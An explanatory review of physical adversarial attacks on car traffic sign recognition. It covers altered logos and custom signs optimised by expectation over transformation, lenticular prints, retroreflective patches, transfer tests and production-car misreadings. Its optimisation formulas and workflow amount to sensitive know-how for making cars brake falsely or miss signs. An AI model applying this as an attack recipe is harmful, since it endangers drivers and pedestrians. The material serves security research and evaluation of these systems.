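# Attacks on traffic sign recognition through logos, adverts, lenticular prints and retroreflective materials

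## How a car reads traffic signs and how an attack can separate the camera's view from the driver's

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the camera system in a car that detects and reads traffic signs. Drivers mostly see its output as a speed limit on the dashboard, though some driver-assistance systems also use it to stop the car or hold it to the limit. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen use a windscreen camera for TSR. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, point out that TSR relies on camera images alone, so lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot correct a misread sign.

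Since 2017, researchers have built physical objects that cause traffic sign recognition systems to make errors. Most of these attacks put visible stickers on real signs or replace the whole face of the sign, and passers-by can often see that something is wrong. A smaller body of work looks for ways to make the system detect something different from what people on the road see. These attacks use logos and adverts that a model classifies as signs, lenticular prints whose picture changes with the viewing angle, and retroreflective patches that brighten in a car's own headlights.

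### From a video frame to a sign on the dashboard

Car makers do not publish their TSR software, so researchers build their own. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), which introduced both the logo attack and the lenticular attack, describes a simple system in enough detail to follow one frame through it.

A camera behind the windscreen recorded 30 frames a second, each 2704 by 1520 pixels, and the system processed every fifth frame. To detect signs, the software first smoothed the frame, extracted the edges and searched them for circles with a Hough transform, which counts how many edge points lie on each possible circle. This gave the centre and radius of each circle found. The software then cropped a square around the circle from the original frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels.

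The next component, a neural network trained on 43 types of German traffic sign, received only those 1,024 pixels, each with three colour values. The network computed a raw score, called a logit, for each type, and its last layer turned the logits into confidences between 0 and 1. The system reported the type with the highest confidence if that confidence exceeded a set threshold. Otherwise it discarded the crop as a false detection.

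The detector searched only for round outlines, so a round logo could pass it as readily as a speed limit sign. Resizing the image to 32 pixels across also removed detail. The test signs were 30 inches (76 cm) across, so each pixel covered at least 2.4 cm of the sign, and any finer lettering never reached the classifier, even if a driver nearby could read it.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.5% of the benchmark's cropped validation images of genuine signs. The system was weaker at finding signs, and the whole chain reached a mean average precision of 77.1% on full street scenes. This measure falls when a system misses signs or reports false ones.

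A two-stage system uses a detector to crop the sign and a separate classifier to label it. A single-stage system uses one network to find and label signs together. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) write in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, the paper behind the retroreflective attack, that a single network is simpler and needs less computing but handles many sign types badly. With 314 types, for example, they say its performance is no longer acceptable. They therefore expect single-stage systems mainly in cars that a driver still supervises, and two-stage systems in cars that must recognise many signs.

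Faster R-CNN, a widely used detection network, and the faster YOLO family both count as single-stage for TSR because they find and label signs within one network. Computer vision papers often call Faster R-CNN a "two-stage detector", though, because inside that network it first proposes regions and then labels them.

An attack on a classifier that receives an image already cropped to the sign only has to make the label wrong. Zhao and colleagues (2018) observe in *Seeing isn't Believing* that an attack on a detection network must also control whether the network finds an object there at all, and must do so while the distance and angle change as the car moves.

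### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong answer, generally in a way that would not mislead a person. In the best-known road example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), a classifier labelled a stop sign with a few black and white stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though people still recognise it as a stop sign.

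An altering attack makes the system read a real sign as a different one. A hiding attack makes it miss a real sign, such as a stop sign at a junction. An appearing attack makes it report a sign where there is none. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which could make a car brake hard in fast traffic. Some papers use other names for these attacks. *TPatch* (2024), a study of patches that an attacker triggers from a distance, calls appearing attacks "creating attacks".

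Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, which is normally the case with a production car. Attackers usually get around this through transfer, which means building the attack on a model of their own and relying on it to work against the target model too.

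An attack optimised against one detector often fails against others. Ma and colleagues took an appearing attack that Zhao and colleagues had optimised against one version of YOLO and pasted it into 1,000 digital scenes. That version reported a stop sign in 98.6% of the scenes. Of seven other detectors, Faster R-CNN reported one in 20.4% and the other six in fewer than 7%. A high white-box success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a car whose software the attacker has never seen.

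A printed attack faces a further difficulty. An image that fools a model on a computer tends to stop working once the camera views it from a slightly different angle or in different light. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. An ordinary attack searches for an altered image x′ that makes the model's probability for the target label y as high as possible. Expectation over transformation instead maximises an average:

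$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\right]$$

T is a collection of random changes, such as rotation, rescaling and brightening, and t is one change drawn from it. A limit on how far x′ may differ from the original picture keeps the alteration small. At each step, the computer draws several new changes, applies them to the current image and adjusts the image to improve its average result across them. For a roadside sign, the changes simulate the views a camera gets as the car approaches.

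This averaging makes an attack much more likely to work when the sign's appearance changes. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked 1,000 small images of traffic signs with and without it, using alterations of about the same overall size. Before any further changes to the images, the two versions had almost equal success rates, at 99.1% and 97.9%. After random changes of perspective, brightness and size, the averaged version succeeded on 95.5% of the images and the ordinary one on 46.7%.

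However, the method is limited by the changes on its list. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Eykholt's team thought synthetic changes were too narrow to model physical conditions, so it added photographs of real signs taken at different distances and in different light.

### Three gaps between camera and driver

With both stickers and crafted logos, the driver and the camera see the same object in the same light. A crafted logo is disguised because it contains features that the model uses to identify a sign but that people ignore. It serves the appearing goal because it works without a real sign present.

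Ma and colleagues measured this difference with generated pictures of stop signs that each lacked one feature. When the word STOP was missing, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the pictures and the detector did in 82%. When the octagonal shape was missing, people did in 35% and the detector in 62%. Lettering mattered most to people, while shape mattered more than lettering to the detector. The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size, because the team made only three pictures for each missing feature and optimised all of them to fool a detector.

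A lenticular print consists of interlaced strips of two or more pictures under a sheet of small lenses, so the picture a viewer sees depends on the viewing angle. The camera and the driver's eyes are in different places, and if their viewing angles differ enough, the camera captures one picture and the driver sees another.

The model correctly reads the sign shown to the camera, so the attack is black-box and needs no knowledge of the model. If both pictures are traffic signs, this is in effect an altering attack, because the driver sees one instruction and the car registers another. If the driver's picture is a logo, it is an appearing attack. The attack depends on the driver and camera viewing the sign from different angles, and a driver whose eyes pass through the camera's viewing angle would see the camera's picture.

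Retroreflective patches look different in daylight and in headlights. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, and road authorities rely on it to make signs legible at night. A patch in the same colour as the sign beneath it is hard to notice by day, but in headlights it returns a strong beam towards the car, and the camera records a bright shape across the sign. The patch works by spoiling a real sign, so it serves the hiding and altering goals.

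A retroreflective patch separates the camera's view from the driver's less completely than a lenticular print does. The driver also sits close to the headlights, so the patch brightens for the driver too. The material reliably makes the sign look different from the approaching car at night than it does to anyone who inspects it by day or stands to one side of the beam. The attack still depends on the driver recognising a stop sign with a bright rectangle on it when a model does not.

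### Why one success rate cannot stand beside another

Nearly every paper on these attacks reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack works, but the papers differ in what they count as an attempt.

| Unit | What the rate divides | Example | What the rate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital image | Images labelled as the target, by all altered images | Sitawarin and colleagues, altered traffic signs: 54.3% | Printing, camera, detector |
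| Simulated view | Randomly transformed copies labelled as the target, by all copies | The same signs: 36.7% | Printing, real light, detector |
| Frame with a detection | Frames labelled as the target, by frames in which the detector found a sign | Two printed signs made the same way: 92.8% | Frames in which the detector found nothing |
| Any frame | Frames in which the system reports the false sign, by all frames | Ma and colleagues, printed pictures outdoors: 83.3% | What the car does with the frames |
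| Drive | Drives on which the car displays the false sign, by all drives | Ma and colleagues, two production cars: 97% | Where on the approach the attack worked |

Sitawarin and colleagues used one method and one classifier, yet their success rates range from 37% in digital tests to 93% on the road. The gap reflects how the tests were run rather than a stronger attack on the road. The digital tests covered 440 altered signs with randomly chosen targets, while the road tests used two printed signs that had already done well in simulation. Those two only had to make one speed limit pass for another, which the team suggests may have helped. The road figure also excludes frames in which the detector missed the poster. Eykholt's team cropped every tenth frame to the sign before classifying it, so their drive-by rates of 100% and 84.8% don't test detection at all.

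Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Sitawarin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the specific false label they had chosen. Tsuruoka and colleagues, whose patches disrupt recognition of real signs, counted any wrong label or missed sign, which is easier to achieve.

Counting frames overstates how much evidence a test provides. In the 2018 road tests, the car started about 25 metres from the sign and approached at roughly 16 km/h, so each run lasted five to six seconds and gave the system about 34 frames to process. Three such runs yield about a hundred frames, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same view in the same light, so there are far fewer independent trials than frames. In tests on production cars, researchers count whole drives, which are separate trials, but there are usually between three and twenty for each condition.

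An attack's success rate per drive depends on its success rate per frame, the attacker's goal and the car's software. Wang and colleagues give an example of an attack that succeeds in 50% of frames because it fails throughout one half of the car's approach to the sign and works throughout the other. Many production cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, a design called spatial memorization. In such a car, a hiding attack with this success rate fails on every drive because the car detects the sign during half of the approach and stores it. An appearing attack with the same rate succeeds on every drive, since the car stores the false sign in the same way.

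## Why a sign classifier gives traffic sign labels to things that are not signs

The classifier described in the previous section has 43 possible answers, each a type of German traffic sign. It is a closed-set classifier, which must give every input a label from a fixed list, and its list has no label for "not a sign". Sitawarin and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on traffic signs is reliable only for traffic signs, yet it returns a label for any image. A company logo is an out-of-distribution image for this classifier, meaning one unlike its training data.

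### How softmax turns scores into confidences

The last layer of the classifier converts logits into confidences with a function called softmax. If the list has K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the confidence in label k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the confidences add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has only three labels and receives a crop of a round logo. The logits below are invented.

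| Label | Logit | Confidence | Confidence if every logit is 10 lower | Confidence if every logit is 5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing | 2.0 | 63% | 63% | 99.3% |
| No passing | 1.0 | 23% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 14% | 14% | 0.05% |

The classifier labels the logo "bicycles crossing" with 63% confidence. Lowering all three logits by 10 leaves this confidence unchanged, because softmax depends only on the gaps between them. Even if low logits meant that the logo matched every sign badly, softmax would discard that information. Multiplying the logits by 5 widens the gaps and raises the top confidence to 99.3%. High confidence therefore means that one label scored far above the others, which can happen even when the object is not a sign.

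With 43 labels, the top confidence cannot fall below 1/43, or about 2.3%. The system needs a further rule, such as a minimum confidence, to reject an object. In *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a short companion to their main paper, the classifier labelled an unmodified logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the system discarded it as a false detection because the confidence was too low.

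### Confidence and consistency across 100 views

A car's camera captures a roadside object many times as the car approaches, so a single reading matters less than the whole series. Sitawarin and colleagues simulated this by making 100 versions of each test image, randomly varying the perspective, brightness and size. They then counted the labels the classifier gave and averaged its confidence in the most frequent ones.

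The classifier consistently gave real traffic signs the correct label, with a confidence very close to 1. It gave unmodified logos different labels depending on the transformation, with low average confidence. It labelled plain coloured discs with high confidence, but the label was arbitrary and depended heavily on the disc's orientation and brightness, so a slight change of camera angle could change the label.

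The team tested only seven logos and three blank discs (orange, white and blue), so the results show a pattern but not how common it is. The discs still show that a classifier's confidence isn't always low when it sees an unfamiliar object.

These results suggest two simple filters. A system can set its confidence threshold close to 1, which removes most cases where the classifier labels an ordinary logo as a sign. It can also ignore any object whose label keeps changing from frame to frame, which removes the blank discs that the threshold would let through. An ordinary object would pass both filters only if the classifier gave it the same wrong label, with high confidence, in frame after frame.

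Both filters rely on errors being accidental. An attacker who alters a logo can optimise for the two properties that the filters check (the next section explains how). In the same test of 100 views, the altered logos received the attacker's chosen label consistently and with high confidence, and the altered discs mostly did too. The filters use only labels and confidences, which are nearly identical for a well-crafted logo and a real sign. Raising the threshold further would not separate them, and would eventually make the system miss real signs seen in poor light or from far away.

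### Why networks can be confident about unfamiliar images

The problem is older than the research on logos and isn't specific to traffic signs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced meaningless images that networks labelled with near certainty. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which made random changes to a set of images, kept whichever image scored highest for each label, and repeated this over many generations.

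"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" describes using evolved images to attack one network that read handwritten digits and another that sorted photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. Within 50 generations, the digit network was at least 99.99% confident that images resembling television static were digits. The photograph network was harder to fool, and after 20,000 generations of static its median confidence across labels was only 21.59%, although 45 labels had an image that scored at least 99%. Regular patterns worked better, reaching a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

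Nguyen and colleagues offer a leading but unproven hypothesis. A classifier of this type learns boundaries between labels, which divide up the set of all possible images, including vast numbers that look like nothing in the training examples. An image far from any boundary can receive high confidence however little it resembles those examples. It only has to contain the features that distinguish one label from the others on the list. The evolved "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background.

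They also suggest that more training data and more labels may make a network harder to fool. By that reasoning, the sign classifier should be closer to the digit network than to the photograph network in how easily it is fooled. It had 43 labels and about 39,000 original training images. The digit network had 10 labels and 60,000 images, and the photograph network had 1,000 labels and 1.3 million images. This comparison is based only on the number of labels and images, since Nguyen's team did not test traffic signs.

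Part of the overconfidence has a mathematical explanation. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.

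The proof takes an image x and multiplies all its pixel values by a number α. As α grows, the scaled image eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps widening. Softmax then does what it did in the last column of the table above:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \; p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

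This holds for almost every starting image, as long as no two logits have exactly the same linear part in any region. Hein's team considers this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness and so α cannot grow without limit. They therefore also tested images made by scaling up random noise and then forcing the pixels back into the valid range. Four normally trained networks still assigned confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of these images.

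Their measurements on ordinary pictures are a better guide to what a threshold can achieve. A network trained on photographs of house numbers had an average confidence of 98.0% on new house numbers and 73.2% on photographs of animals and vehicles. With a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the house numbers, the network also accepted 34.8% of the animals and vehicles. For a network trained on the animals and vehicles, the equivalent threshold accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. When the team optimised noise images to raise each network's confidence, all the images passed the threshold. None of these networks read traffic signs, so the percentages don't carry over to sign classifiers, but the results for logos follow the same pattern, in which unfamiliar images get lower confidence on average and optimised ones do not.

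Softmax is only part of the cause. Hein's team also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from the distance between an input and the training examples, give nearly equal confidence to every label when the input is far from all of them. With 43 labels, each would get about 2.3%, and any sensible threshold would reject the input. The false labels come from combining a fixed list of labels with a network whose logits can stay far apart on images unlike those it was trained on.

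### How a detector learns to reject background

Detection networks such as Faster R-CNN and YOLO learn from whole street scenes in which people have marked the objects of interest. Everything unmarked counts as background, including shopfronts, trees, wheels and most adverts. Training penalises the network for reporting a sign in those places, so it learns to report no sign, which the closed-set classifier cannot do. Faster R-CNN has a background label for this, while a YOLO network can give every label a low score.

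Sitawarin's system had no such protection at the detection stage, because its circle detector was not trained to distinguish signs from other circles. In a two-stage system with a trained detector, a logo would first have to be detected as a sign. The results with logos and blank discs are therefore good evidence about closed-set classifiers, but much weaker evidence about complete systems trained to recognise background.

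How well a classifier learns to reject background depends on its training examples, however. Nguyen and colleagues added a label for fooling images and retrained their networks. The median confidence that new fooling images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7% for the photograph network, but the extra label didn't help the digit network. After 15 rounds of retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the digit network's training set, and the algorithm that generated them still found new ones that scored 99.99%. The team suspects that the artificial patterns were easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

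Round logos and traffic signs are both flat graphics with bold colours and simple shapes, so they may be harder for a classifier to tell apart. A trained detector can also be attacked deliberately, as Zhao and colleagues showed with an appearing attack optimised against YOLO.

### Adverts and shop signs that production cars misread

Car makers warn their customers about accidental misreadings. Honda's online manual page *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* says that the system may display signs that don't exist when a signboard or structure has a similar colour or shape to a real sign. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the system can mistake numbers or pictures on other signs for the speed limit.

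The best-known Honda case involves Tenkaippin, a Japanese ramen chain whose logo is a red disc with a white brushstroke across it. SoraNews24 (2018) collected photographs, posted by two drivers in December 2017 and September 2018, of Honda dashboards showing a "Do Not Enter" sign near the chain's restaurants. Two reports nine months apart make a one-off glitch unlikely. But the logo looks so much like the real sign that even a detector trained on background could easily make the same mistake. The photographs therefore show that a shop sign can trigger a false reading in a production car, but not whether Honda's software has a closed-set classifier.

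Tesla's cars have braked because of such errors. In 2020, soon after Tesla released a feature that stops its cars at stop signs and traffic lights, an owner posted a video of his car slowing for a Burger King sign on a 40 mph road and then carrying on. Tesla fixed the fault in a later update, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). The car may have carried on because the label changed as its view of the sign changed, as happened with the unmodified logos, but the video doesn't show what the software computed.

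Burger King used the video in a one-day promotion that offered free burgers to drivers whose cars made the same mistake. Several owners posted pictures, but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reported that none of them had reproduced the error. The promotion therefore added little evidence that the error was common.

Another Tesla made a more persistent error in 2021. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a Model 3 that kept braking on the same stretch of road, and in one video went from 35 mph to a complete stop. After several drives, the owner noticed a billboard with a large picture of a stop sign. The camera system had recognised the picture correctly but did not distinguish an advert from a real sign. Checking for consistency between frames would not help, since the picture looks like a stop sign in every frame.

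Clothing can cause the same confusion, but the known cases were deliberate. Carscoops reported that a video maker in Arizona stopped Waymo's driverless taxis by wearing a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. Some viewers thought the cars had stopped because he seemed about to step into the road, so he repeated the test from the pavement, and a car still stopped. The results were less consistent at night. He suspected that the cars' software classified him as a construction worker holding a stop sign, in which case stopping would be reasonable.

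None of these reports gives an error rate. Drivers post the misreadings they notice, and nobody counts the adverts that cars pass without incident. Speed-limit systems have been tested systematically, but the tests don't separate misread adverts from other causes of error. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three production cars on real roads, and all three displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Such systems may use satellite navigation and map data as well as a camera, so these errors can't be attributed to misread adverts. A check against the limits that UK law allows would have caught them whatever their cause.

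## How a logo or a blank disc is changed until a model reads it as a traffic sign

An unaltered logo rarely passes as a traffic sign, because the classifier labels it with low confidence and changes the label from view to view. In 2018 Sitawarin and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a change to the logo that would make the classifier give it one chosen traffic sign label, with high confidence, in many simulated views. They outlined the method in *Rogue Signs* and developed it in *DARTS*. An attack that starts from a logo or a blank disc can be used where there is no traffic sign, unlike most earlier attacks on sign classifiers, which started from a real sign.

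### From a picture to a printed sign

The attacker first chooses a picture and a target label, such as "stop". A single drawing is enough, so the method does not need the photographs of real signs that Eykholt's team used.

A program then finds the outline of the sign in the picture and builds a mask, a grid with 1 for each pixel on the sign and 0 for each pixel of background. The mask confines the changes to the sign. The program shrinks the picture and the mask to 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier's input size, and the optimiser searches for the best change at that size. The search runs for 3,000 steps, which took about a minute per sign on the team's hardware.

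Finally, the program enlarges the change and adds it to the original high-resolution picture. The logo therefore keeps its sharp edges and lettering, and only the change is coarse, made up of patches of colour.

The system later shrinks the filmed sign back to 32 pixels, which can blur the alteration. To prepare for this and for different viewing angles and lighting, the method uses expectation over transformation with three kinds of random change. A perspective transformation moves the four corners of the picture, which covers tilting, rotation and shearing. A brightness transformation adds the same amount to every colour value and clips the results to the valid range. Resizing imitates a sign seen from nearer or further away. The team chose differentiable transformations so that it could calculate how each pixel of the original affects the classifier's output for a transformed copy.

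### What the optimiser minimises

Sitawarin and colleagues write the search as

$$\min_{\delta} \;\; c \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x + M\cdot\delta)\big) \; + \; \max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_p,\, L\big)$$

Here x is the shrunken original picture and δ is the change to it. Both contain 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. M is the mask, and multiplying δ by it sets every change outside the sign to zero. τ₁ to τ_B are random transformations, with B = 128 in the team's standard setting.

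F is a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to predicting the target label. The first half of the formula averages this loss over the B transformed copies. This formula minimises a loss instead of maximising a probability, as the earlier formula for expectation over transformation did.

The second half penalizes visible changes through the norm ‖δ‖ₚ, which measures the size of the change. The team mostly used p = 1, which adds up the absolute changes to all 3,072 values. A larger constant c gives more weight to fooling the classifier and less to keeping the change small.

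The penalty is whichever is larger, the norm of the change or the constant L, so shrinking the norm below L doesn't reduce the penalty further. Without L, the optimiser would keep shrinking the change for as long as the simulated copies still received the target label, and the result could be so faint that it disappeared in printing or filming.

The team set L to 30, and its altered logos had an average norm of 34.89. This is an average change of about 1.1% when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The changes were uneven, however, and the team considered 0.3 a reasonable upper limit on the change to a single pixel in most of its altered images.

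### The logit loss, step by step

The loss compares the logit of the target label T with the highest logit among all the other labels:

$$F(x) = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq T}\,\phi_j(x) - \phi_T(x),\; -K\Big)$$

φ_j is the logit for label j. The inner maximum picks out the target's strongest competitor. If the competitor leads, the loss is positive, and if the target leads, the loss is negative. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −K, so a lead greater than K brings no extra reward.

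The table continues the three-label example from the previous section, with "stop" as the target and K set to 10. All the logits are invented.

| Stage | Bicycles crossing | No passing | Stop | Loss | Confidence in "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logo | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 14% |
| Label has just changed | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1 | 43% |
| Later in the search | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 − 7.0 = −6 | 99.6% |
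| End of the search | 0.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 | −12, cut off at −10 | 99.999% |

In the second row the classifier already labels the logo "stop", but its confidence is too low to pass a sensible threshold, and a slight change of light could switch the label back to "bicycles crossing". *DARTS* needs a result like those in the last two rows, where the lead of "stop" is large enough to survive a change of view. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, likewise warns that with K at zero in this loss, any further slight disturbance may undo the attack.

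The cut-off also focuses the optimiser on the harder views. Once the target leads by K in one view, improving that view further does not lower the average over views, so the optimiser can lower it only by improving views where the lead is still less than K.

Carlini and Wagner introduced this loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which compared seven formulations of the attacker's goal. The best produced changes about a third as large as the worst, and the difference between two logits was among the best. Goals based on the softmax confidence did worse because softmax is almost flat when the target label's logit is far below the highest one. In one test, the slope of such a goal averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half near the finished adversarial example. No single value of c suits both, because a value large enough to start the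 search makes the later steps so greedy that the size of the change has almost no influence on them. Logits change at a much steadier rate during the search.

Sitawarin and colleagues varied these settings in attacks on high-resolution pictures of real traffic signs. With K at its standard value of 100, 36.65% of simulated views received the target label. Doubling K raised this to 50.91% but made the changes about a third larger, and so more visible. Removing the random perspective and brightness changes reduced the rate to 6.26%, so most of the attack's robustness comes from these simulated views.

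### A faint change to a logo or bold colours on a disc

The team used this objective in two ways. In the logo version, the mask covers the whole sign, so the optimiser can alter any part of the logo, and the penalty keeps the changes small. The team says these changes usually blend into the logo's detail.

In the custom-sign version, the attacker starts from a plain coloured disc and draws a shape on it. The mask limits changes to that shape, which the optimiser can fill with any colours. The team effectively removed the penalty by setting c and L to large numbers. A large L makes the penalty the same for all but enormous changes, and a large c gives nearly all the weight to the loss. The shapes were a circle, a heart, a star, a cross, the words "Hello, World!" and a combination of these. The results look like multicoloured graffiti or lettering on a plain sign, although the optimiser sometimes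 left part of the shape unfilled.

People are meant to overlook the change to a logo, but they can easily see the colours on a custom sign and are meant to take them for decoration.

The team tested neither assumption on people. It used the norm of the logo changes to measure their visibility, and acknowledged that finding the best measure would still require user studies. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that a small red circle on a white background is much more noticeable than a light grey one, yet can have the lower norm. The average change of 1.1% is therefore weak evidence of whether a driver would notice an altered logo.

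### Results on a computer

For the digital tests, Sitawarin and colleagues altered each of seven logos towards 20 randomly chosen target labels, which gave 140 altered logos. They made 180 custom signs by combining three blank discs, six shapes and ten targets. For comparison, they altered 22 pictures of real traffic signs towards 20 targets each.

The table gives the digital and simulated success rates for the white-box attack. The simulated rate counts ten randomly transformed copies of each picture.

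| Starting picture | Altered pictures | Digital success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 140 | 85.71% | 65.07% |
| Blank disc (custom sign) | 180 | 29.44% | 18.72% |
| Real traffic sign | 440 | 54.34% | 36.65% |

Logos were easier than real signs to alter so that the classifier read them as a chosen sign. The team doesn't explain this, but the classifier's behaviour on unaltered pictures suggests a reason. It labels a real sign correctly with a confidence close to 1, so an attacker has to close a large gap between the correct label and the target label. The gap is much smaller for a logo, because the classifier isn't confident in any label.

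The same reasoning may partly explain the low rate for custom signs, since the classifier also labels plain discs with high confidence. The team attributes the low rate to confining the change to a drawn shape, which is a stricter limit than keeping the change small. The seven logos and three discs are too few to settle the question.

The optimiser failed on 20 of the 140 logos and 127 of the 180 custom signs, even though it could use any colour on the custom signs. These failures qualify the claim in *DARTS* that an attacker can make any image adversarial with an imperceptible change. However, an attacker can choose among many logos, shapes and target labels, and needs only one combination that works.

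In the digital tests, the attack worked less often when the change had to be printable. Its success rate was 99.1% on small benchmark images, which needed no mask or enlargement, but 54.34% on high-resolution pictures of real signs. The two sets contain different pictures, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of enlargement exactly, but the result on small images clearly overstates how well a printable attack would work.

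### Results from a moving car

For the road test, the team chose two altered logos, two custom signs and two altered real signs that had performed well in the simulated views. It filmed the printed signs on the slow approach from 25 metres described earlier and averaged each result over three runs.

The system gave the target label to the logos in 52.50% of the frames in which it detected them, to the altered real signs in 92.82%, and to the custom signs in 96.51%. In two published frames, it classified a logo as "no passing" and "Hello, World!" as "stop", both with a confidence of 1.0. Some frames taken from about 25 metres away already produced the false label.

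Custom signs did best on the road and logos worst, the reverse of their order in the digital tests. Much of this reversal comes from how the team chose the custom signs. About 53 of the 180 had worked digitally, and the team took two of the most reliable to the road. The 96.51% road figure therefore covers only two very good custom signs, while the 18.72% digital figure covers all 180. For the logos, the team suggests that one of the chosen examples had a particularly difficult target label.

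*Rogue Signs* gives slightly different road results, 56.60% for logos and 95.24% for custom signs. Its abstract gives a success rate "in excess of 95%" for both physical and virtual tests, but the virtual results behind that figure come from the small images of real signs. The 95% figure therefore does not apply to adverts and logos.

### How 3.33% became 97.71%

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested whether signs made for one network would fool another. They trained the second network on the same pictures of German signs but gave it four convolutional layers instead of three. For the road results, they ran the second network on the videos they had already recorded.

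| Starting picture | Digital success on the second network | Simulated success on the second network | Road success on the second network, best sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 14.28% | 12.57% | 32.73% |
| Blank disc (custom sign) | 3.33% | 6.00% | 97.71% |
| Real traffic sign | 7.14% | 6.08% | 96.68% |

Custom signs were the least likely to transfer in digital tests and the most successful on the road. These results are compatible because the digital rate is the share of custom signs that fooled the second network (6 out of 180), while the road rate is the share of frames in which one particular custom sign fooled it.

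If those six signs fooled the second network in almost every view and the other 174 never did, the average over all the signs would be about 3.33%, while the best sign would score close to 100%. The best sign's score alone shows that at least one sign transfers well, but not how hard it was to find.

Two custom signs picked at random would include at least one of the six only about 7% of the time, but the team chose signs that the first network labelled as the target consistently and with high confidence. A large lead for the target label on one network probably makes transfer to a similar network more likely.

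The choice also explains why the custom-sign rate was higher on the second network (97.71%) than on the first (96.51%). The team points out that the first network's rate is an average over two signs, while the second network's rate counts only the better one.

The paper is less clear about whether the team chose the best sign by its results on the first network or the second. An attacker with no access to the second network could use only the first. If the team used the second, the advantage would be modest with just two candidates, but the figure would still be an upper estimate for a true black-box attack.

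The shared training pictures also made transfer more likely. The team assumed that the attacker had the same training data as the maker of the target system. This was a common assumption in such research at the time, but a car maker's training data would normally be secret.

### How much the result depends on the system

The team's system was probably easier to attack than a production car's. Its detector accepted any circle, so the optimiser only had to fool the classifier. If the detector had been trained to reject background, the optimiser's objective would also have had to include making the detector report a sign.

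The road rates also leave out the frames in which the detector missed the sign, which can make them much higher. Suppose a car processes 34 frames as it approaches, the detector finds the poster in 20 of them, and the classifier reads "stop" in 19 of those 20. The published measure would be 95%, although the system reported the false sign in only 56% of all frames. Neither paper reports how many frames the detector missed.

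However, an appearing attack can still succeed if it works in only a small share of frames. If a car has the spatial memorization that Wang and colleagues describe, a logo that works in half of the frames could be as effective as a custom sign that works in nearly all of them, provided that the car's own detector and classifier accept the logo as a sign at all.

The classifier was small, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The papers don't give its confidence threshold. On the road, its average confidence in the target label was about 0.95 for both logos and custom signs, so a threshold of 0.99 would have removed some of the successful frames. It might also have removed frames of real signs filmed in the same conditions.

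The team does not report driving past the unaltered logos and discs for comparison, so it is unclear how often the system would have detected a sign there anyway.

The transfer results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a trained detector, because both networks received their input from the same circle detector and had the same fixed list of labels.

### What later researchers repeated and extended

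The team published its code, the trained networks and some of the altered signs through its research group at Princeton University. The release omits the datasets and some of the experiment scripts, but the German sign images are available separately, so other researchers can check much of the digital work. The road results come from six printed signs and one camera, and no independent team appears to have repeated the drives with logos or custom signs.

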